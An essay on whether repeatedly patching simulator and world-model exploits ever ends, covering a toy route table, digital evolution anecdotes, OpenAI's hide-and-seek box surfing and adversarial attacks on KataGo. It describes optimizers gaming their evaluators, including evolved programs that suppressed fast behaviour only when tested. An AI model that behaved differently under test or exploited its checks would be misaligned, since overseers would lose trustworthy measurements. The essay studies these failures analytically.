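# Whether patching simulator exploits one at a time ever terminates

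## The patching loop and three meanings of "ending"

A world model is anything that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. Some are simulators that programmers write by hand, based on the laws of physics or the rules of a game. Others are neural networks that learn to predict from recordings of earlier behaviour. A planner is any optimizer that searches for actions that score well in a world model. It may compare sequences of actions directly or use simulated trials to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both count as planners when they work inside a world model. Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones because a simulated robot can fall over a million times without damaging any hardware.

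*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses "world model" only for learned predictors and treats simulators as a separate but related concept. A wider definition that includes simulators is more useful for studying exploitation, because planners exploit errors in both.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) points out that a planner that selects the plans its world model rates best can keep both good plans and plans the model overrates. The longer it searches, the more overrated plans it can collect. An exploit is a plan that the planner prefers only because the model overrates it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives a simple example in a maze whose model has a faulty wall. The agent clips through the wall and reaches the goal in three steps, while the route that is actually possible takes seven.

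In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a level of the video game Doom, letting it practise only inside a neural network that imitated the game. In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing. When the researchers removed almost all of the network's randomness, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, and it survived for 2,086 time steps on average, close to the ceiling of 2,100. In the real game, the same agent lasted 193 steps, compared with 210 for an agent that moved at random.

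A patch is a change to the world model, or to the rules around it, that removes a discovered exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber turned the network's randomness back up, which makes such exploits harder to find. At the best setting they tried, the average score inside the network fell to 918 and the score in the real game rose to 1,092. At the next higher setting, the real score dropped to 753. In robotics the usual patch is more data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes how engineers gather more real-world experience whenever a planner exploits an inaccurate model, then retrain the model on it.

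The patching loop strings these pieces together in four steps.

1. The planner searches for the plan with the best score in the current world model.
2. Someone runs that plan against a truth check, which is whatever decides if a plan really works: the real world, the full program, or a reference simulator that everyone trusts.
3. If the plan does worse than the model predicted, someone patches the model.
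4. The planner searches again in the patched model.

A plan that fails at the second step is a counterexample, which shows that the current model is wrong. If the plan passes, the loop stops. Ha and Schmidhuber outlined a similar cycle for tasks harder than those they tested: act in the real environment, retrain the model on the recorded data, retrain the agent inside the model, and repeat until the agent completes the task. Because the cycle stops when the task is complete, exploits could remain in the model.

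### Five routes

Suppose a planner must choose among five routes, and routes with higher values are better. The world model is a table with one predicted value per route. Nobody knows a route's true value until someone drives it.

| Route | True value | Prediction at the start | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
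| C | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The planner picks A for its predicted 10. The test drive yields 2, and the patch writes 2 into the table. Now B leads with 9, and B turns out to be worth 3. C leads next with 8 and proves to be worth 7. After this third patch C still leads, with a correct 7 against 6 for D and 5 for E, so the next search returns a route whose prediction matches the truth and the loop stops. Nobody has driven E, the best route of the five. (Strictly speaking, only A and B were exploits. C would have led the table at its true value as well, and the third patch merely took one point off its score.)

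A loop like this has to stop. Each round either ends the process or replaces a wrong entry with a right one, and a right entry never needs a second patch, so a table of *n* routes allows at most *n* patches. This argument assumes that the table is finite, that the truth check makes no mistakes, and that a patch doesn't change other entries. All three conditions are harder to meet in real problems. A robot that chooses among four moves at each of 25 steps has 4²⁵ possible plans, or about 10¹⁵, which is finite but too many to test one at a time. A robot arm with continuously variable motors has infinitely many possible plans.

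Patching a neural network in one place also changes its predictions elsewhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues refitted a learned model of the puzzle game Sokoban on 100,000 comparisons between imagined sequences, chosen without regard to where the model was weak. Its average prediction error rose from 0.038 to 0.043. When they concentrated the comparisons on situations where the model was uncertain, the error fell to 0.026. If patches can damage predictions that were already right, the loop no longer has the guarantee that holds for the five-route table.

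The example also shows that the loop can stop while the table is still inaccurate. When it stops at a route worth *v*, it has established only that the *predictions* for the untested routes do not exceed *v*. If the table never underestimated a route, this would prove the chosen route the best, because each true value would be at or below its prediction and so at or below *v*. A single underestimate invalidates the proof. The planner always takes the highest entry, so it exposes only overestimates and leaves E, which has the lowest prediction at 5, untested.

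This qualifies the usual expectation of what the loop does to a learned model. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the expectation that the model will show fewer and fewer defects and that the agent's behaviour will settle in regions that real data cover well. Both happen among the five routes, where the number of wrong entries falls from four to one and the planner settles on a route that someone has driven. But the planner still loses two points on every trip because of the remaining error, which more rounds of the same search would never reveal.

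### What an ending can establish

"The loop has ended" can mean that no exploits exist, that this planner can't find any, or that none causes a loss above some tolerance.

That no exploit exists is the strongest claim. It covers every plan in the set under consideration, whether or not any planner would come across it, so it takes a proof or an exhaustive check to establish. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies a formal version. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its predicted value. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair π and π′ with

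J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that reality ranks one of them higher and the model ranks the other higher. The definition is wider than the ordinary notion of an exploit, because it also catches plans that the model underrates. By this standard the patched table is still exploitable: C beats E by 7 to 5 in the table, and E beats C by 9 to 7 on the road. The same paper proves that on rich enough sets of policies almost any imperfect model is exploitable in this sense, which makes the strongest ending a rare one.

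Most experiments can support only a claim about a particular planner. A weaker planner that looks only at C, D and E would pick C, need one patch and stop, while A keeps its false 10. A planner that looks at all five routes would pick A at once. This kind of ending therefore holds for one search method at one search strength, meaning the amount of optimization the planner applies in iterations, samples, training compute or steps of lookahead. The samples can be very sparse. The standard planner that Tian and colleagues studied draws 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 plans from a continuous space. If such a search finds no exploit, that is evidence about the places it looked, and a longer search or a different method may look elsewhere.

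Another way to relax the demand is to ignore exploits no larger than a tolerance, written ε. If an overestimate of one point does not count, the five-route loop stops after two patches, because C's predicted 8 is close enough to its true 7. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a matching definition, in which a pair of policies counts only if one leads by more than ε in the model and the other leads by more than ε in reality. At the start, the worst pair among the five routes is A and E. A leads by 5 in the table and E leads by 7 in reality, so the table is exploitable at every tolerance below 5. After three patches, the worst pair is C and E, with a gap of 2 on both sides, so the table is safe at a tolerance of 2. The drop from 5 to 2 shows that a loop can make measurable progress even if the model never becomes exactly right.

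If no exploit exists in a fixed set of plans, then no planner can find one there and none exceeds the tolerance. Neither of these two weaker results implies the other, or that no exploit exists. The planner that ignores A and B stops with an overestimate of eight points still in the table, so its failure to find an exploit doesn't limit the damage another planner could do. A model whose errors all stay under one point may still contain exploits that the planner finds at every search. Even if no exploit exists now, one may appear when the set of plans grows, as it does when a robot gains a new tool or a planner starts to look further ahead. These differences matter for proposals to refine a safety world model, which people would rely on to rule out harmful plans, until no planner can break it, because a run of failed attacks doesn't show that other planners would also fail.

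### Wrong predictions and wrong goals

An exploit relies on a wrong prediction of what will happen, whereas reward hacking relies on a wrong score for what does happen, so correcting the predictions won't fix it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) isolated the scoring problem by letting a planner search in the true simulator, where its predictions were always right, with a scoring network that had learned from human judgements. When the planner searched hard, a robot arm opened a drawer in none of 20 runs, although the simple imitation policy that the planner started from opened it in 10 out of 10. People can easily confuse the two errors in the maze. Someone who compares the path through the wall with the path around it may judge the first better at the task, because it is shorter, and the second more realistic. Only the judgement about realism helps to repair the world model.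 *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, draws a similar line between systems that game a training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment.

### What to ask of each case

Patching loops in evolution experiments, board games, robotics and software verification look very different. To compare them, we need to know what finds the exploits, what serves as the truth check, how much each patch covers, and whether the loop stopped and in which sense. In the five-route example, the planner finds the exploits, a test drive is the truth check, and each patch covers one route. The loop stops because this planner checks every route and finds no remaining overestimate.

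Something other than the planner can search for the model's errors. *SAFER* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, stages in advance the failures a planner would run into and has an expert annotate them, then also refits the model on the states the planner actually reaches. Staging failures can expose errors that a planner optimizing its score would miss.

The answers are less clear-cut in a recent robotics case. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner to move a cube with a robot arm. One of their learned world models predicted a successful grip even when the gripper missed, with the cube attaching itself to the arm "magically", and the planner learned to exploit this. They ran the planner in the benchmark's own simulator, which served as the truth check, then refitted the world model on the planner's attempts and retrained the planner.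 One such patch covers a whole family of missed grasps rather than a single entry in a table.

Success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 percent with that world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 percent with another, on a test where an arm that does nothing scores 56 percent. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds, and for the first model the second round did no better than the first on the validation tasks. They report that refitting reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that the question of when it recurs "remains open". Their loop stopped because they had finished their two rounds, which does not count as an ending in any of the three senses.

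## Digital evolution: organisms and robots that exploited their simulators

Digital evolution breeds computer programs, virtual animals or robot designs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that do best. In most experiments, researchers score each candidate with a formula called a fitness function. In others, the candidates compete for computing time, and those that copy themselves fastest take over. Researchers have been patching simulators against this kind of search since at least the early 1990s, long enough to see what happens after a repair.

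Much of what researchers saw is recorded only in anecdotes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for them on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018; published in *Artificial Life* in 2020). They call it a "greatest hits" collection and leave the question of how common the surprises are to future surveys. Anecdotes chosen for surprise can show that exploits recur in many different simulators, but not how often they occur, and they probably leave out cases where one routine patch ended the problem. When an anecdote ends with a successful patch, we know only that the patch worked for the search the researchers were running.

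### The organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University works with Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Performing certain tasks on the numbers they receive makes programs run faster and therefore replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness against harmful mutations separately from replication speed, so he needed to stop replication rates from improving. After each mutation, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

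The test environment served as a small world model that predicted how fast a mutant would replicate in the population. Ofria used these predictions to keep fast mutants out. An exploit here is an organism that survives because the test underestimates how fast it replicates.

Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that he was supplying the same input numbers in every test. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test but replicated at full speed in the population. He told the magazine Discover (2005) that the organisms were playing dead. "I can't get them to stop adapting," he said, and at that point he had no fix.

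According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria's first patch made the test use the same random mix of numbers that organisms met in the population, so they could no longer recognize the test by its numbers. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The surviving organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that made them faster. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of skipping it during the test and passing as slow. Since the system tested only new mutants, an organism that passed by chance could then make exact copies that were never tested.

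Repeating the test would probably have slowed this down without stopping it. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times and deleted any that was fast even once, an organism that performed its task half the time would have passed with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An organism that performed it a tenth of the time would have passed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and still gained a little speed. Stricter testing would have favoured organisms that performed the task more rarely.

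Ofria's last fix removed the separate test. Instead, the system tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated in real time any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues call this fix successful but don't say how long the later runs lasted.

The last fix worked because the system now measured the same rate that Ofria wanted to hold down, so no organism could have a low measured rate and a high real one. The earlier versions had judged an organism by a sample of its behaviour from somewhere else, and selection could act on any difference between that sample and the organism's life in the population. That difference was at first the familiar numbers and later luck. In effect, Ofria replaced the world model with the truth check and applied it to every organism all the time. He could do this because a fast organism did no lasting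 damage before the system removed it.

### Free energy for swimmers

Ofria could measure his population directly instead of using his model, but a researcher who breeds virtual animals has no real ones to measure and must repair the physics. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred populations of several hundred creatures made of blocks, selecting them for tasks such as swimming or moving over land. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first calculated motion with the Euler method, which worked well at ordinary speeds. Swimmers then evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and small errors in the calculation added up to "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

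A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let *x* be its position, *v* its velocity and ω its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The Euler method moves time forward in steps of length Δt and assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each step. The new position and velocity are

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The amplitude A is the greatest distance the weight reaches from its resting point. It satisfies A² = x² + (v/ω)², and the energy of the swing is proportional to A². With the new values,

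A′² = (x + vΔt)² + (v/ω − ωxΔt)² = A²(1 + (ωΔt)²).

When we multiply out the squares, the terms 2xvΔt and −2xvΔt cancel, and the remaining terms are positive. A frictionless weight would keep the same amplitude forever, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. On a graph of *x* against v/ω, the true motion follows a circle, and each Euler step moves along a tangent and ends outside the circle. *Symplectic integration methods* (Roussel, 2019) derives the same factor in terms of the spring's stiffness and the weight's mass.

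The formula also helps show why evolution favored fast twitches. With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 48 percent in energy over one second. At five swings per second, its energy grows roughly 12,000-fold in the same time. These figures don't apply to Sims's creatures, because a limb in simulated water loses energy to drag and has muscles pushing it. But the steep rise with frequency helps explain why their slower strokes caused no trouble.

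The obvious repair is a shorter step. The table shows how the energy of the weight grows from a starting value of 1.

| ωΔt | Steps per swing | Energy after one swing | Energy after ten swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 1.87 | 519 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 1.065 | 1.87 |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 1.006 | 1.065 |

Cutting the step to a tenth takes ten times as much computing and lets the weight swing ten times as long before the same error builds up. Krauss and Maitre (2017) conclude in *Harmonic motion* that the Euler method fails for this kind of motion whatever the step size. A shorter step can keep the error below a chosen tolerance for a given trial length and range of frequencies, but a longer trial or a faster twitch would push the error above that tolerance again.

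A small change to the Euler method stops the energy from steadily growing. Roussel calculates the new velocity from the new position instead of the old one. The method then exactly conserves a quantity close to the true energy, so the energy only fluctuates. At ωΔt = 0.1, the fluctuation stays within about 5 percent however long the simulation runs, whereas the Euler method multiplies the energy by 519 in ten swings. Krauss and Maitre describe a closely related method, in which the errors cancel over each full swing, and note that people more often use the Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times within each step.

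Lehman and colleagues don't specify how Sims repaired his simulator, but their remark that it "first" used the Euler method suggests that he replaced that method. He also had to fix a second flaw, an error in the collision code that threw jumping creatures into the air when they knocked corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims patched both flaws, creatures evolved that moved in many other ways without breaking the laws of physics.

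### Blocking a behaviour or removing its cause

Later researchers had the same kind of trouble with a professionally built physics engine. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial engine in 1999 and early 2000, using time steps of 0.05 seconds. They typically bred 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations. Some creatures evolved movements that involved forces too large for the engine to resolve at that step size. Numerical errors built up until the creature "exploded" and its parts flew off in random directions.

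Taylor and Massey counted the warnings that the engine issued for each creature and aborted the trial when there were too many. They also checked for signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities. These checks caught failures without removing their cause, which would have required a shorter time step and a slower simulation. They found the engine's next version much more stable, but they expected evolution to find the weak spots of any engine and thought that every such system would need similar checks. If they are right, nobody should expect to finish patching exploits.

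Nick Cheney and colleagues combined both kinds of repair when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a rule of thumb that gave robots with fewer cells a longer time step. Robots evolved with so few cells, and therefore such long steps, that their bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum number of cells to rule out the tiny bodies and increased the damping on contact with the ground. They also changed the step-length calculation to reduce the sinking, which was the source of the energy. Lehman and colleagues record no later exploit in this simulator, and they describe robots from the same system that crawled like inchworms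 or galloped like horses.

Patching worked less well in a case where the repair only excluded the bad result. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, but the next search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably been vetted on arrangements that occur in nature, and forbidding one impossible arrangement did not improve its predictions about the others.

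Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored nearly everything they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by eating every second item. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order, because a network then had to recognize the objects to score well. Randomizing was not enough in Ofria's experiment, because an organism could still pass the test by luck and keep its advantage afterwards.

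These cases suggest that removing the cause of an exploit ends the cycle of exploits and patches more reliably than blocking the behaviour, but there are few cases, and a narrow repair is sometimes enough. In the video game NERO, players train a team of evolving robots and can place walls to teach them to go around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's physics engine and let them climb straight up the walls. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the developers fixed the physics engine or only blocked the climbing.

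A repair can also create the next loophole, which never happened in the table of five routes. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Creatures then evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, and their scores were nearly ten times better. Lifting the foot would have earned nothing extra under the old rule. The flaw was in the score, not the simulated physics, since a real pole would topple too. But a change to a simulator can backfire in the same way if it lets a new kind of movement score well.

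### Watching the result

In most of these stories, a person discovers the exploit by looking at the winning design and finding it absurd. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to view their simulated solutions regularly, because a high score doesn't reveal how a candidate earned it. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post on a University of Tsukuba laboratory blog, describes a case from this year. A student evolved virtual soft robots and sent in a graph of the best score in each generation. The score rose and then levelled off, as it should in a healthy run. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The post doesn't mention a fix.

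According to the post, such cases are easy to catch in robot evolution because the results are easy to see, but the same thing could happen in problems that are harder to visualize. Even with robots, a video reveals only errors that look wrong. If a swimmer got an extra 5 percent of its energy from integration errors, it would look slightly better at swimming, and a researcher who judged by eye would stop patching with that error still in the simulator.

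## Hide-and-seek: six rounds of strategy in one physics engine

In most of the evolution stories, a single search ran in a simulator that people repaired between runs. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment put two competing teams in the same simulator and let each respond to the other over hundreds of millions of games. The researchers recorded when each new strategy appeared, so we can see how much time passed between strategies, which we can't learn from the evolution stories.

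### The game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and six colleagues describe a virtual arena with walls, boxes and ramps. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that competing agents create for each other. MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research, calculates how everything in the arena moves and collides. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, each team had one to three agents and a game lasted 240 moves. The seekers were frozen for the first 96 moves while the hiders prepared.

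Agents move by applying a force to their own bodies. They can also turn, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The hiders score +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. Agents earn nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

The researchers trained both teams by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against each other. The agents started with random behaviour, and whenever one team improved, the other faced a harder game.

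### Six phases

The researchers distinguished six phases. An episode is one game. The episode counts below come from their paper, except the last, which Quanta Magazine reported.

| Phase | New behaviour | Episodes so far | Since the previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million | 25 million |
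| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million | 75 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million | 10 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the forts ("box surfing") | 380 million | 270 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | 458 million | 78 million |

The first four phases didn't surprise the researchers, who had built ramps for climbing and boxes for hiding behind. They believed ramp defence would be the last phase. The teams then played another 270 million episodes, more than twice as many as all the earlier phases had taken, before the seekers began to surf on boxes. Anyone who stopped the run at 300 million episodes would have seen 190 million without a new strategy and could reasonably have concluded that the sequence was over.

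Only the fifth of the six phases relies on questionable physics, so at most one of them is an exploit. Building forts and using ramps are sensible strategies in a world with boxes and ramps, and locking objects is an ordinary defence.

### Why a box can be surfed

Baker and colleagues trace box surfing to how agents move. An agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is on the ground, and an object it has grabbed moves with it. A seeker on top of a box can therefore grab it and push itself forward, taking the box along.

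On the ground, this shortcut does no harm. A person who walks pushes backwards on the floor, and the floor pushes the person forwards. Since the floor doesn't visibly move, a simulator can leave out the backward push. But a box does move when someone pushes it. Let *m* be the mass of the agent, *M* the mass of the box, *F* the force the agent applies to itself and *f* the friction between the box and the floor. The agent holds on to the box, so both have the same acceleration *a*. In the simulator,

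(m + M)a = F − f,

and the box slides whenever *F* is greater than *f*. A real person who pushed off from the box while holding on to it would push it backwards just as hard, which gives

(m + M)a = F − F = 0,

and the box would stay where it was.

Shorter time steps reduce the error that gave Sims's swimmers free energy, but they would not stop box surfing, because the backward push is missing at any step size. Removing the cause would mean changing how agents move, for example by letting them push only while they touch the ground.

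Whether box surfing counts as an exploit depends on what the agents represent. A small drone that pushes against the air with a propeller really could drag along a box it was sitting on. There is no real arena to compare the simulation with, so the researchers had to rely on their own idea of how such a game should work. Dharna and colleagues say box surfing exploits a bug. Baker told Quanta Magazine that his team had not expected it to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." His team left it in the game, and it became one of their best-known results.

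### Patches by the hiders and patches by the designers

The hiders countered the seekers' tricks by changing how they played, while the simulator stayed the same. When the hiders lock every box, surfing no longer helps the seekers, but the engine still allows it. If the hiders miss one box, or a new team of hiders has not yet learned to lock them, the seekers can surf again.

Locking the ramps was also a narrower patch than it looked, because it stopped seekers from moving the ramps but not from climbing them. In phase five, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. Quanta Magazine shows hiders pulling the ramps inside their fort instead. That would have blocked surfing too, because the boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp.

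The designers' patches changed the game itself. Dharna and colleagues report that the first versions of the arena had no boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers stopped the running by putting walls around the arena and adding a penalty of 10 for any agent that left a square 18 metres wide, which is large next to the usual reward of 1. The account in OpenAI's captions, which Packt Hub summarizes, is slightly different. Without the penalty, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran endlessly.

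The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at certain angles, which put them out of the seekers' reach. Thor Benson, in a 2019 article for the magazine Inverse, describes this as one of several glitches that helped the agents win. The wall that stopped the hiders from running away probably made this trick more useful, since it also kept the seekers from fetching the ramp. Baker and colleagues describe an extra penalty for taking objects outside in a smaller version of the game, called "quadrant" because its single room fills one corner. They don't describe one for the main version.

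Another exploit let seekers launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues list this among the unintended behaviours but don't describe a repair. OpenAI is unlikely to repair it later, because the company has archived the code that generates the arenas and says it expects no updates.

One exploit can also hide another. If the hiders had pushed every ramp through the wall in every game, the seekers could never have climbed onto a box, and nobody would have learned that boxes can be surfed. A designer who then fixed the collision code would have seen surfing appear and might have blamed the fix, although the flaw was already there. Because patching one exploit may make others reachable, the number found so far is a poor guide to how many remain.

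### How much search it took

How far the sequence went depended on how intensively the researchers searched. Training repeatedly collects a batch of experience and uses it to adjust the agents' policy. OpenAI reports that runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached phase four within the episodes allowed. With batches of 32,000 or more, the number of episodes needed changed little with batch size, though training was much faster with larger batches. The runs with smaller batches might have reached phase four eventually, but someone who saw only those runs could have concluded that no new strategies would appear after the seekers learned to use ramps.

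Another comparison weakened the search by giving the value function less information. This second network predicts during training how much reward an agent will collect, which helps the method work out which actions were good. In the main experiment, it could use information about objects and agents hidden from view. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent itself could see, the run never got past phase three, although the arena and its physics were the same.

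The researchers also varied how much they randomized the arena. In the full version, the walls, rooms, team sizes and objects changed from game to game. With less randomization, fewer phases appeared. This result is harder to interpret, because a simpler arena may contain fewer strategies or may just give the agents fewer chances to discover them.

The first explanation is plausible for the quadrant arena in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), which has two hiders, one seeker, one ramp and only one box. The hiders block the door with the box and lock it in place. Training produced four phases, ending with ramp defence. More training might have added little, because phase five requires a free box for the seeker to surf on.

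### Would there be a seventh phase?

Baker and colleagues first expected the sequence to stop at phase four, but two more followed. In their discussion, they called the strategy space of hide-and-seek "inherently bounded" and judged it unlikely to go beyond the six phases they had seen.

The second judgement has a better argument than the first. By phase six the hiders lock the ramps and boxes and the seekers can't unlock them, so the seekers can't move anything and can do little except run around and look. But this argument assumes that the physics contains no other surprises, and the researchers had already seen ramps pass through walls and seekers fly off ramps. It also assumes that the hiders have time to lock everything. With more boxes or a shorter preparation period, they might have to leave a box unlocked.

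The run itself provides little evidence that phase six was the last. Benson puts the whole experiment at nearly 500 million games, which leaves about 40 million after the hiders learned to lock the boxes. Earlier in the run, 270 million games had passed without a new strategy before box surfing appeared.

A direct test would continue the same game for several times 270 million episodes after phase six, and repeat it from different random starting points. A sharper test would freeze the hiders and train new seekers against them, as researchers have done with Go programs. A third test would fix the force that makes surfing possible and retrain both teams. If they stopped at phase four, that would support the view that the arena allows only a few strategies. If a new trick appeared in place of surfing, that would suggest the limit of six was an accident of one run.

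Later work has mostly stopped short of these tests. *AutoDIME* (2022) used a second learning system, a "teacher", to choose where boxes and ramps started in the quadrant game. It followed one run through the four phases expected in that version. *SRL* (2023) used far more computing power, over 15,000 processor cores, on a version with a map twice the size. It measured progress by the number of ramps the hiders locked during preparation, the phase-four behaviour. Its results therefore show more about how fast large-scale training reaches ramp defence than about what might follow box surfing.

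The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), changes the planner more than the amount of computing. Chi, Miao, Shi and colleagues had agents built on a pretrained AI model play the game, with one hider and one seeker taking turns. The agents saw the arena through generated images and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they wrote down lessons for the next. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 and seekers were crossing walls with ramps by round 10, so reaching phase three took at most 50 games instead of about 100 million.

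Chi and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison of efficiency, because their agents already knew about ramps and walls from pretraining and the 2019 agents started from nothing. Still, it shows that the number of games before a strategy appears depends heavily on what the planner already knows. We therefore can't use the 270 million quiet episodes before box surfing to estimate how long another planner would need to find it. Chi and colleagues report no box surfing, but the run they describe is short and has only one agent on each side. A pretrained agent that did start to surf might have read about the 2019 experiment. A trick that nobody has described before would be much better evidence that the game has more strategies left to find.

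## Go: nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It has no physics engine to exploit and applies the rules of Go exactly, but its neural network, which predicts who will win from a given position, can be wrong. The network learned to make these predictions from games KataGo played against itself. To choose a move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The search is therefore a planner that relies on the network as its world model.

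An opponent can win by luring KataGo into positions that the network overrates. The developers can then train the network on the games it lost, and someone can train a new opponent against the updated version. This is the patching loop with an unusually good test of whether an attack worked, because the winner of a finished game is easy to determine and never in doubt. Researchers also froze one side while they trained the other, which nobody did in hide-and-seek, and they recorded how much compute each round took.

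### A trick with passes and a trick with rings

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the strict scoring rules for computer play, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary scattered stones through KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed before removing them. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.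 The adversary lost its next 1,000 games, and the next adversary they trained won no games this way.

That second adversary found the cyclic attack. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

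The cyclic adversary won 97 percent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much KataGo searches, and 4,096 is already more than it needs to beat the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it was winning by exploiting something KataGo misjudges, not by playing Go well.

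### KataGo's own repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The patch worked against the adversary that prompted it, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games when KataGo used only 32 visits.

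The defence didn't work for long against new attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that retraining the original adversary against the repaired network raised its win rate from 0 back up to 92 percent, with 8 percent of the compute used for the defence. KataGo lost less often when it searched more. The table shows the attacks on three successive versions of KataGo, with training compute in GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics chip).

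| KataGo version | New attack | Extra training (GPU-days) | Adversary's wins | Wins against much more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, with a nearly fixed inner shape | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 91% at 512 visits | falls sharply above 1,024 visits |
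| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a large oblong ring | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. The developer found that older versions misjudged the same positions, so the repair had not created the flaw.

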